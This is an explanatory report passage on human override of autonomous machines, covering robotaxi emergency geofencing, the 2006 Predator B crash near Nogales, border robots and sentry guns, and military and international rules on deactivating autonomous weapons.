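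The statute's definition of an emergency may not cover some protests. It requires a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A march announced a week earlier is not obviously unexpected, so the police might have no power to send the message until violence had begun. In Los Angeles, that could have been too late for cars already in the crowd. Companies can also keep their cars away voluntarily, and Waymo has good reason to do so after losing five cars.

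### When an order to leave meets an order to stop

Suppose a dispatcher marks four blocks around a burning building. A firefighter has used the voice link to ask the company to hold one robotaxi inside the area, because a charged hose lies across the road in front of it. The company then directs its fleet to leave. If the car follows the latest instruction, it drives over the hose. If it stays, the dispatcher, who can see only that it has not left, may send someone to find out why.

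Neither the statute nor Article 3.8 ranks the two orders. The firefighter's order should normally prevail, because the person at the scene can see the hose. The Cruise collision also shows what can happen when a stopped car moves off without detecting what is around it. The order to leave should stay pending until the firefighter, or someone else at the scene, releases the car. The company's staff would have to ask for that release, since a crew fighting a fire will probably forget the car.

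A passenger complicates this. Waymo tells riders whose car cannot proceed to stay seated with their belts fastened, though they may use their own judgement and get out. Staying seated is good advice on a busy road but not in front of a wildfire. If a firefighter orders a car to stop near a wildfire, the company needs to know whether anyone is inside and, if so, tell them to leave.

In a large evacuation, it would often be better for empty robotaxis to park in side streets than to leave, because hundreds of them leaving at once would join residents' cars on the same few roads. Waymo did roughly this in December, when it told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. But the geofencing message defined in the statute can only direct cars to leave or avoid an area. An official who wants them parked has to telephone the company, which may not agree.

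### The companies' position and the evidence since July

Waymo apologised to San Francisco for the disruption, but told the state commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. It pointed to its fixes and its round-the-clock incident managers, and says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders. It also opposed any fixed response time for passenger support, arguing that a standard would hinder innovation because staffing and response times may change as a fleet grows and its cars handle more by themselves.

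That objection concerned passengers, not fire crews, but remote assistance raises the same question. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, drew the opposite conclusion, that the power cut showed regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. Waymo is right that a fixed number of assistants per car would soon be out of date. A standard based on results, such as a limit on how long a car may block a junction while it waits for an answer, would let the company choose whether to hire more staff or reduce how often its cars need help.

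Waymo and the city agree that the companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. Waymo was noncommittal about the DMV's final rules, saying that it was reviewing them and appreciated the chance to contribute (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

There is little evidence yet of how the new duties work. KQED reported that traffic broke down in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, three days after the duties began, and that a city supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry. Mayor Lurie later asked the state to tighten its rules. It would be unfair to judge geofencing by that day. If the city gave notice only when the law took effect, the companies had until mid-August to set up the channel.

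The DMV's new reports may provide more information. Companies must report every quarter on cars that became immobilised, starting with the first full quarter after the regulations took effect. If that was July to September, the first reports were due on 30 September. Article 3.8 also requires reports on collisions, system failures and miles driven, but not on how quickly a company answered its hotline or how long its cars took to leave an avoidance area.

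Police can now also issue a notice to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. Koopman told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what happens afterwards is what counts. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in each car, and it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. These overrides are powerful, but they work over days or months. A city could test whether the two-minute rule helps a fire crew by sending a geofencing message as a drill at rush hour and timing how long the last car takes to leave.

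## The border drone that its own controls shut down

A robotaxi that loses contact with its supervisors can usually wait in the road, but an aircraft has to keep flying or come down. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) surveillance drone crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but injured nobody. The drone was a Predator B, a propeller aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds. Investigators found nothing wrong with its engine. The pilot had accidentally cut off the fuel while moving control from one console to another, and his crew then switched off the radio link he needed to turn the fuel back on.

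Guzzetti and Schulze (2008), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, describe this as the first drone accident formally investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The Board used recordings from the control station to time the main events to the second.

### How a camera lever stopped the engine

The crew flew the drone from a ground station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two almost identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the drone from the first console while a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could move control to the second.

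Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on the console's role at the time:

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind, with the engine off | Narrows the iris |

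Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle, so the engine would stop if a pilot took over the second console without moving the lever.

Shortly after the pilot began his second shift at 3 a.m., the lower screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent that he needed the other console, and the agent left the station. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot checked that the stabilisation system was on and the ignition was ready, the first two items on the checklist for changing consoles. He missed the third, which was to match the lever, because he was working without the checklist. He told investigators that he was in a "hurry", according to extracts in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*.

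The checklist also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. CBP's procedures gave the second seat to an avionics technician, who was in the station but did not take it. The recordings show what followed:

- 3:32:57: control moves to the second console.
- 3:32:58: the lever is in the stop position.
- 3:33:01: a warning that the engine is out appears on a screen.
- 3:35:03: all data and video from the drone cease.
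- About 3:50: the drone hits the ground.

### Two minutes to find the mistake

The pilot had about two minutes between the warning and the loss of all contact. He noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The Board concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong.

The station did little to help him identify the problem. On the first console, engine readings appeared on the main flight display and turned red when they fell too low. The second console did not normally show them, because a camera operator does not need them. The engine warning appeared on a lower screen, among several other highlighted warnings that were not sorted by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought the drone had lost its satellite connection.

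The main display was apparently blank, so the pilot could not tell whether the second console was working. The pilot told the technician that it had frozen too, but it had not. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP compares a frozen console to a home computer that hangs and leaves the user to guess which functions still work.

The two men then decided to cut the drone's radio link so that it would fly itself. The pilot described this as his own decision, while the technician said that he had advised it. The technician switched off the circuit breaker for the ground antenna. The second console was working, so cutting the link removed their only means of reopening the fuel valve. The decision would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen, because a drone on a programmed route is safer than one that nobody controls.

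The pilot's former instructor came in shortly afterwards, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong position. CBP had let the pilot fly only on condition that an instructor was in the station, but this one had been in a building across the tarmac, and the pilot had to call him by mobile phone. By the time he tried to restore contact, the drone was too low for the radio, which needed a direct line of sight.

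Even with the link on, the crew might not have had much longer. CBP had recently raised the drone's operating height from 13,000 to 15,000 feet to keep it in radio range. The drone took about 17 minutes to descend from 15,000 feet to the crash site at 3,800 feet, or about 660 feet a minute. At that rate it would have dropped below 13,000 feet after about three minutes. That could have been enough time for an instructor in the next seat to find the mistake, but probably not for one who had to walk over from another building.

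### A lost-link procedure that needed a working engine

Spot's simplest response to a lost heartbeat is to sit down. A Predator B has to fly somewhere, so its crew loads a lost-link route before each flight. On losing contact, the drone normally does the following:

1. It turns to a preset heading and climbs at full power for 51 seconds, unless it is already near or above its preset lost-link altitude.
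2. It flies to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along that heading, at the preset altitude.
3. It follows a loop of programmed points until the crew restores the link.

The drone could not land without a link. If the crew never restored the link, the drone would run out of fuel after up to 30 hours and crash somewhere along the loop. The route had no safe place for it to come down. A contractor had chosen the points using a satellite-image website with pictures up to three years old, and CBP had checked them on the same website. Neither used any other method to check whether the points were above people's homes.

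At Nogales, the drone turned onto its lost-link route and glided. Its software could steer but could not reopen the fuel valve, which, like a factory emergency stop, would stay closed until a person reset it. That made the accident certain, because the people who could have reset the valve had no connection to the aircraft.

The drone had a backup satellite link, through which a crew could adjust its autopilot, and an automatic ignition system. But when the engine stopped, so did its generator, and the drone shut down equipment to save its battery. The satellite link was among the first equipment it shut down, and the automatic ignition would not work without the link. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues call this a single-point failure because the loss of engine power disabled both of the backups meant to deal with it. They argue that an ordinary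 reliability analysis could have predicted the failure.

To save battery power, the drone also turned off its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. The drone then sank out of the airspace reserved for it, between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, and controllers could no longer keep other aircraft away from it. It might have left that airspace even with a working engine, because the pilot who set up the flight had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet and nobody increased it as the drone flew further out.

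Controllers did not know the route either, because CBP had changed it without telling them, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The drone had flown home by itself before, so a supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news that it had landed. By then it had been on the ground for more than half an hour. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, which would have alerted other pilots.

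A better lost-link procedure would have included a plan for engine failure. If the drone glided at roughly the 105 knots it uses for a lost-link climb, it covered about 30 nautical miles in those 17 minutes. This rough figure suggests that a drone programmed to look for empty ground within gliding range would have had many places to choose from.

### The pilot and the design

The Board gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved console failures, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak supervision by CBP as contributing factors. The pilot was poorly prepared. He had flown 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five required training events, two of which covered handovers. General Atomics had no Predator B simulator for him to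 practise on.

Carrigan and colleagues put more weight on the design. They describe the error as mode confusion, which happens when a user loses track of what state a machine is in and it then behaves unexpectedly. More training helps, they write, but designers should assume that operators will make mistakes. The NTSB seems to have agreed, since it first asked CBP to change the aircraft's control system to prevent accidental shutdowns.

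Earlier failures also support the design explanation. In July 2004 the crew of a Coast Guard drone, a very similar General Atomics model called the Altair, switched operating positions and cut off the fuel in the same way, but managed to restart the engine. In the month of the Nogales crash, the FAA published *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), which named the transfer of control between stations as one of three main flight-control problems with drones. The US Army had also lost a Shadow drone when someone accidentally sent it the command to stop its engine.

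Handovers were likely to be frequent because the consoles kept freezing. One log recorded 16 such failures in the four and a half months before the crash, or about one every eight days. If each had led to a handover in flight, and pilots had forgotten the lever once in every 50 handovers, the engine would have stopped nearly once a year. This overstates the risk somewhat, because some of the failures happened on the ground, but it shows that even careful crews would eventually have made the mistake.

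The crews had come to treat the freezes as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. When two occurred on the day of the flight, technical staff swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, and the system then worked. The Board warned that such a swap might move an unsolved fault to the backup console.

### The 22 recommendations and what came of them

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. Among other things, the Board asked the FAA to apply the emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to drones and to require operators to report safety malfunctions within 30 days. CBP received more recommendations because it largely regulated itself. Government aircraft are exempt from many FAA rules, and the FAA had temporarily waived the requirement to prove that this drone was airworthy, partly for national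 security reasons.

The best public evidence of what followed is a survey of crews who flew General Atomics drones in American civilian airspace. Concannon and Worrells collected 39 usable responses in spring 2012, from a population of fewer than 100, for *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*. The table shows how many respondents agreed that their aircraft or organisation had each safeguard in place.

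| Problem at Nogales | What the Board asked CBP for | Crew who agreed it was in place (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Handover could stop the engine | Prevention of accidental shutdowns | 34 |
| One tone for every fault | Clear warnings, in order of urgency | 24 for sounds, 28 for displays |
| Transponder lost on battery power | A transponder that keeps working | 37 |
| No restart once the link had gone | A restart that needs no line-of-sight link | 32 |
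| No safe place to crash | A route to a safe zone | 39 |
| Consoles kept freezing | Causes found and corrected | 28 |
| Lone pilot overloaded | A backup pilot readily available | 26 |
| Telephone calls not recorded | Recording of all calls | 4 |

On this evidence, CBP and General Atomics improved the lost-link routes most and the warnings less. Six years after a crew misunderstood an alarm, 15 of the 39 respondents did not agree that the sounds were adequate. Only 13 agreed that modern knowledge of human factors had shaped the controls they used. The survey's weaknesses are that Concannon worked for General Atomics and that the answers show what crews believed, not how the aircraft would perform in a test.

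Concannon and Worrells report that General Atomics changed both hardware and software to eliminate accidental shutdowns. In 2007 the NTSB could not assess a change, proposed after the crash, that would block a handover while the levers were in different positions, because CBP and the manufacturer had not yet released the details. CBP also treated the whole FAA authorisation for the flights as sensitive, so the Board could discuss parts of it only in general terms. Outsiders therefore still have little evidence for judging whether the central fault has been fixed.

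### Why a handover needs as much design as a stop

A stop control can shut a machine down by mistake, and in an aircraft that may cause the accident the control was meant to prevent. Designers therefore have to guard against accidental use while keeping the control easy to use on purpose. The Predator's lever did not prevent accidental use, because the pilot stopped the engine without moving the lever.

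The simplest remedy is an interlock, which blocks the handover until the levers match. Carrigan and colleagues recommend a warning and a lockout of this kind. But an interlock could trap a pilot at a dead console in an emergency. The system should therefore compare the new console's levers with what the aircraft is doing, not with the old console, which may have frozen. It should also show the pilot which lever is wrong, since pushing one lever forward takes only a second.

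A better design would keep the engine running through the handover, whatever the new lever's position. The lever would take effect only once the pilot had moved it to match the engine's current state, and stopping the engine in flight would require a separate, covered switch. The engine would then keep running even if the pilot forgot to move the lever, whereas an interlock still relies on the pilot to respond correctly when it blocks the handover.

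Someone should also stay at the outgoing console until the incoming operator has given a small command and seen the machine carry it out. At Nogales, this test would have shown the pilot that the second console worked, and he would have had no reason to cut the link. Police robots need the same routine when a shift ends or a tablet's battery runs low, particularly if the robot is in a crowd.

Takeover can work well when the new operator has a good view and a working link. A British drone was preparing to land at Lydd Airport after a flight over the English Channel when both its engines stopped, probably because of a data error on board. A pilot on the ground who could see the aircraft took control and landed it safely, according to the accident report *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2 G TEKV*. The runway was nearby, and he could see whether the drone was responding to his commands instead of having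 to work it out from a blank screen.

### Robot dogs, towers and drones on the border today

CBP still flies Predator Bs, over cities as well as desert. It sent one over the Minneapolis protests in 2020 and flew them over Los Angeles during the protests of June 2025. A lost-link route over a city has to avoid far more people than one near Nogales, so the safe zone the Board asked for matters more over cities. CBP's crews fly the Predator Bs remotely, and agents also pilot small drones with rotors.

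The agency's autonomous surveillance towers involve less human control, but they also do less. A tower's radar detects movement, its camera turns towards it, and software classifies what it sees as a person, a vehicle or an animal. The tower then alerts an agent, who decides whether to send anyone. Congress has encouraged this independence. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025, allows CBP to spend its new tower money only on towers that it has tested and accepted as autonomous, which the law defines as able to adjust their operation without continuous human command.

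Switching off a tower harms nobody directly, though it may leave a lost migrant undetected. The agent's freedom to disbelieve an alert is a more useful override. An agent who treats every alert as a confirmed crossing in effect lets the software make the tactical decision to send armed people.

Robot dogs raise the question of physical force more directly. In February 2022, the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, announced tests of unarmed legged robots from Ghost Robotics for border patrols. According to *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, ground robots would follow preset satellite-navigation trails on regular patrols, and Ghost Robotics was also working with another company to mount weapons on its robot dogs. The tests do not show that robot dogs now patrol the border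 routinely. Publicity about them focused on sensors and terrain, with much less about who could stop a robot or what it would do if its link failed in a canyon.

### The proposed rules on force

The federation, a science-policy group, wants CBP to add a chapter on robots to its use-of-force policy. The chapter would cover any mobile surveillance machine, whether a person steers it or not. Its main rules are:

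- No force by such a machine could ever count as "reasonable", even if an officer fully controlled it. This includes guns, pepper spray and blows from a limb.
- The machine could not stop vehicles, detain or arrest anyone, or threaten to.
- It would have to stay at least two feet from anyone not authorised to operate it.
- It could deliver aid or connect someone to an officer by video or sound, with a signal when the connection began and ended.

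These rules are simple to apply because they do not depend on how autonomous the machine is, so a police department cannot escape them by keeping a person nominally in charge. They would have ruled out a robot like the one in Dallas. They would still allow robots to find people in medical distress, which is their most valuable job. The memo cites an American Civil Liberties Union report on migrant deaths between 2010 and 2021 that involved an on-duty CBP agent or officer. In 22 per cent of those deaths, the cause was medical distress that had begun before the agent arrived, and a robot might have found some of those people sooner.

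The two-foot rule doesn't leave a moving robot enough room to stop. Spot can need more than three feet, so a robot that began braking two feet from someone could still hit them or topple onto them. The required distance should depend on the robot's speed and how it falls.

A larger gap is that the memo's proposed policy text doesn't ban pursuit. It bans only detention, arrest and threats, although the memo's conclusion calls for a rule that robots may never pursue anyone. An agency could comply with the text while its robot dog followed a frightened man three feet behind him across rough ground. The same report attributed 44 per cent of the deaths to pursuits by vehicle or on foot, so this omission could matter more than the ban on pepper spray. The chapter also requires no stop control, perhaps because a machine that may never use force seems not to need one, but the Palo Alto patrol robot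 shows why it still would.

### Whether federal rules still leave a gap

The FAA's authorisation for the Nogales flights required a transponder and restricted flight over populated areas. The Federation of American Scientists' claim that no federal regulations governed how CBP could use uncrewed vehicles, whether remotely controlled or autonomous, was therefore too broad if taken literally. Its main point, which was narrower and stronger, was that no rules written for civilian agencies covered a robot's contact with people on the ground, and that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons was written on the assumption that those people are enemies.

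In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget narrowed this gap with memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It is presumed high-impact if it moves robots in law enforcement settings or drives vehicles where it could seriously injure someone, or if it applies physical force. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits the risk of serious harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

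A robot dog that chose its own path among migrants would probably fall under these rules, so the federation's claim no longer holds for AI-driven machines. But the memorandum does not limit what force a robot may use or how close it may come to someone. It exempts limited pilot projects that meet certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. An agency might seek such a waiver for border patrol.

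The memorandum also covers only AI. An officer steering a robot dog by hand could knock someone down without any AI making a decision. The Nogales crash would probably have fallen outside it too, since the fault lay in a lever, an alarm and a battery-saving routine, and a fail-safe for the "AI functionality" would not have reopened the fuel valve.

A Homeland Security directive of January 2025 barred staff from using AI output as the sole basis for an arrest or other enforcement action. If it is still in force, a robot could not lawfully decide by itself to detain someone, but the directive does not settle what an officer may do with a robot he controls. No public evidence shows that CBP has adopted the federation's chapter, so an officer who drove a robot into a migrant would answer under the agency's general test of whether the force was reasonable. The federation's proposal would remove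 that defence.

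## Armed sentries on borders and the military rules for stopping them

The robot dogs that Homeland Security tested for the Mexican border carried no weapons, but South Korea and Israel have developed border machine guns that soldiers fire from a control room. In every documented use, a person approves the shot, so the gun stops firing if that person loses contact with it. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked both the guns on the Gaza fence and the communications they relied on, which raises the question of whether such a gun should be able to keep firing without human approval when it loses contact.

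### South Korea's sentry guns

In 2006 the South Korean arms maker Samsung Techwin showed the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun meant for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The army tested it there in 2010. According to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, the gun detects people with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to the person detected, then decide whether to fire the gun's machine gun or grenade launcher.

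Sources disagree on whether the SGR-A1 can also fire by itself. *Losing Humanity* says it reportedly has an automatic mode. A company spokesman told reporters in 2010 that the gun could keep watch automatically but not fire automatically. The two accounts may describe different versions, or the mode may exist and the army may not use it. No SGR-A1 is known to have shot anyone in either mode.

The evidence is better for the Super aEgis II, a heavier gun that another South Korean company, DoDAAM, launched in 2010. DoDAAM said it could lock on to a person 2.2 km away in the dark. The gun plays a recorded warning to turn back. An operator has to enter a password to unlock it and then give the order before it can fire. One of the company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version fired automatically, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they worried the gun might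 make a mistake. This is probably true, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent its customers' doubts.

Human approval on this gun is therefore the customers' choice, and a later customer could choose differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some newer weapons can also operate fully autonomously already, and that only doctrine and policy prevent them from doing so. Nobody can tell by looking at such a gun whether its owner has set it to require approval. An inspector would have to find out who knows the password and whether a software update could remove it. A firing circuit that closes only while a soldier holds down a switch would be easier to check.

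A soldier here has time to look, warn and ask questions, so speed, the usual reason for letting a weapon decide, is a weak one. Walking 2.2 km takes about 26 minutes, and running it at three metres a second takes 12. Asking questions matters because some people who cross this border are defectors. In November 2017, a North Korean soldier ran south at the village of Panmunjom while his own side shot at him. A man who crosses the line, ignores a warning to turn back and keeps coming may be attacking or defecting, and a sensor detects much the same thing in both cases. A soldier with a loudspeaker can tell him to put his hands up and see whether he does.

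### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence in about 2008. The manufacturer, Rafael, calls the system Sentry Tech, and its Hebrew name means roughly "sees and shoots". The guns stand on towers under armoured covers. When a sensor or a lookout detects movement, an operator in a control room points the gun's camera at the spot and judges whether anyone there is a threat. The operator then asks a commander for permission to fire and, if it is given, fires with a joystick.

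*Losing Humanity* quotes an Israeli commander who said that the army would have to keep a person in the loop, at least at first. His remark shows that the army had considered removing the person later, but not that it ever did. The accounts of the 2023 attack all describe the guns as remotely controlled.

Nor does human approval protect a farmer near the fence if the operator's orders treat anyone there as a threat.

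### What happened on 7 October 2023

The attack began at about 6:30 in the morning. *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) describes how Hamas first targeted the army's surveillance and communications. Its drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and on some of the guns. Snipers shot at cameras and exposed machine-gun ammunition boxes. Jamming kept the army's headquarters for southern Gaza from sending an alert. Hamas then fired about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes while its fighters broke through the fence with bulldozers and explosives.

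The fence had cost $1 billion, and drones like the ones Hamas used sell online for as little as $6,500, Stars and Stripes reported. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 200 hostage.

Much of the direct evidence about the guns is footage that Hamas published. C4ISRNET describes two of the videos. In one, a small drone hovers over a communications tower and drops an explosive on its generators. The other appears to show the same type of munition blowing up a gun turret on an observation post. Hamas chose what to release, so the footage would not show drones that missed. The Israeli army declined to discuss the failure of its early-warning systems until after the war.

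A remotely operated gun can fall silent for several reasons, and an autonomous mode would help with only some of them.

| Why the gun does not fire | Evidence from 7 October | Could an autonomous mode have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The gun or its ammunition is hit | One video of an exploding turret; reports of other strikes and of sniper fire on ammunition boxes | No |
| The link or its power supply fails | One video of a strike on a tower's generators; reports of jamming | Yes, if the gun was intact |
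| The cameras are hit | Reports of drone strikes and sniper fire on cameras | Only with other working sensors |
| Too few people are there to respond | Reports of minimal staffing and hours of confusion | Possibly |

The attacks on generators probably cut some undamaged guns off from their operators. Carchidi cites reporting that the loss of mobile signals left soldiers who were monitoring the border from further back unable to see it, which also suggests this. But that reporting concerns surveillance in general, and none of these accounts gives separate figures for the guns Hamas destroyed and those it only cut off. The case for autonomous guns based on this attack depends on the second figure, which may have been small.

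Carchidi blames human strategy rather than the technology. The army believed that sensors, drones and remote guns allowed it to keep fewer soldiers at the fence, and it had moved troops to the West Bank. He argues that the equipment worked as designed and Hamas found ways around it. This is mostly persuasive, but it depends on a narrow idea of technical failure. If a cheap drone can disable a gun by bombing a generator, the people who designed the gun's power and communications are also partly responsible.

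### Whether a gun that loses its operator should stay silent

The argument for making a sentry gun hold its fire when nobody is supervising it is the same as the argument for the heartbeat signal on a robot dog. The gun cannot tell a fighter from a fleeing civilian well enough on its own, so it should do nothing until someone is back in control. This leaves a gap in the defences, but soldiers can fill it, whereas a mistaken shot is irreversible.

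Critics of that view reasonably reply that a border gun that shuts down when its radio fails may leave a village undefended, while a patrol robot that does the same is usually just an inconvenience. An enemy can also cause the failure on purpose. An army that has been through an attack like this one will want weapons that work without a radio link.

Several existing weapons can continue an attack without a radio link. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose and strike targets where jamming blocks all radio control. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but the drones could continue to them after losing the signal. A border gun that kept operating after losing its link would be closer to the V2U. It would have to choose its own targets, because operators cannot select intruders who have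 not yet arrived.

Links also fail far more often for ordinary reasons than because of an attack. Suppose that storms and faults cut a gun off for an hour a month, and that an attacker cuts it off for six hours once in ten years. A gun that switched to an autonomous mode whenever it lost contact would spend 120 hours of that decade in the mode because of storms and faults, and six because of the attack. During those 120 hours, the people in front of it would be farmers, smugglers, children and its own side's patrols. Defenders of the mode can argue that it might save hundreds of lives in the other six hours, which is possible if the gun survived the opening strikes and the attackers were easy to tell from everyone else.

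There is another problem with switching modes automatically. Whoever can jam the link then decides when the gun starts choosing its own targets.

An army can make the link between a gun and its operator harder to break while keeping the operator in control. It can bury a cable, give each tower a second power supply and post a soldier nearby who can plug in a controller. A gun that has lost its operator could also keep tracking people and playing its warning without firing. Better protection against drones would help too. Israel had a system on the Gaza border that could detect hostile drones and take control of them, but its final tests were due a few days after the attack, according to the company that developed it. A big enough attack would overwhelm all these measures, but they also deal with destroyed guns and missing soldiers, which an autonomous mode does not.

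### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public rules on stopping such weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision, that phrase had never appeared in the department's policy. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

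Four of its provisions bear on human override:

- Limits: a weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.
- Controls: the interface must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
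- Supervision: a weapon counts as "operator-supervised" only if its design lets operators end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has malfunctioned.
- AI: the department must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed AI system that behaves in unintended ways.

The limit on area is easy to apply to a fixed gun, because an engineer can restrict the arc through which it turns. The limit on time is harder to apply, because a sentry may stay switched on for months, whereas a missile flies for minutes. The directive gives no maximum, so a commander who intends the gun to guard a fence indefinitely could claim to have met the rule.

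The rule about seeking more input also works only if an operator can respond. If the link is lost and the gun is about to exceed its limits, ending the attack is the only option left. But the rule does not require a gun still within its limits to stop just because it has lost contact with its operator.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, was more explicit. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting, after losing communications, any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence, but its definitions partly cover the same case. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only what an operator has selected, so a gun built to pick its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and need special approval. The 2023 text also lists degraded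 communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", but adds that reducing the consequences of failure does not mean minimising risk by never firing. Department officials could therefore approve a gun that keeps shooting when its link fails.

How much scrutiny a border gun would get depends on what its operator does:

- If an operator selects each target or specific group of targets, as the South Korean and Israeli soldiers do, the gun is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.
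- If the gun selects targets and the operator has only a veto, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive exempts some of these from review when they defend a base or vehicle against objects, such as incoming rockets. A gun that selects people gets no exemption.
- If the operator cannot intervene at all, the gun needs the same senior review.

The review takes place twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service, and three senior officials must approve each time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which an army might well claim after losing a border post.

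Approving an attack on a group leaves some doubt about whom the approval covers. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one. The same problem arises if a soldier at a fence approves fire on five men who then run in different directions, and one of them reaches a group of farm workers. The safest reading is that the soldier's approval lapses once he can no longer tell who the five are.

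### The review that President Trump ordered

In 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI that told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order of this kind on 8 June. If that was the same memorandum, the deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

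The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027 and to fund the systems that do best in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A weapon could score well in such tests for working without a communications link, but a reliable override would count only if the testers measured it.

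### What the Geneva experts agreed on

Governments have discussed international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's draft going into its last year of work, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), describes such a weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening in any of these tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters.

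This wording covers a gun programmed to shoot anyone who enters a strip of land, even though a person drew the strip, but not a gun that fires only when a soldier approves a target. It probably also covers a gun that fires unless its operator vetoes the shot, because that gun can carry out all three tasks without operator input. A manufacturer could argue that watching is a form of intervention, so negotiators should settle whether it is.

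A description does not by itself require anyone to be able to stop the weapon. In its 2023 report the group had agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its use, and train its operators. People set such limits before they activate the weapon, which reduces the harm it can do but does not let anyone intervene once it has started.

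The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. Their working draft stated that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so any duty in it to let people intervene or deactivate a weapon remains provisional. The draft also introduced a set of measures with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by an international campaign, asked for those words to be deleted so that the measures would become legal requirements.

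The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed most of the draft. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026) says that its elements reflect areas where governments' views had converged. But the ICRC (2026) wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. For border guns, that ban would matter more than any rule on deactivation, because it would forbid a sentry gun from choosing a person to shoot, however reliable its off switch. It would still allow guns that need a soldier's approval to fire.

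### The Review Conference of November 2026

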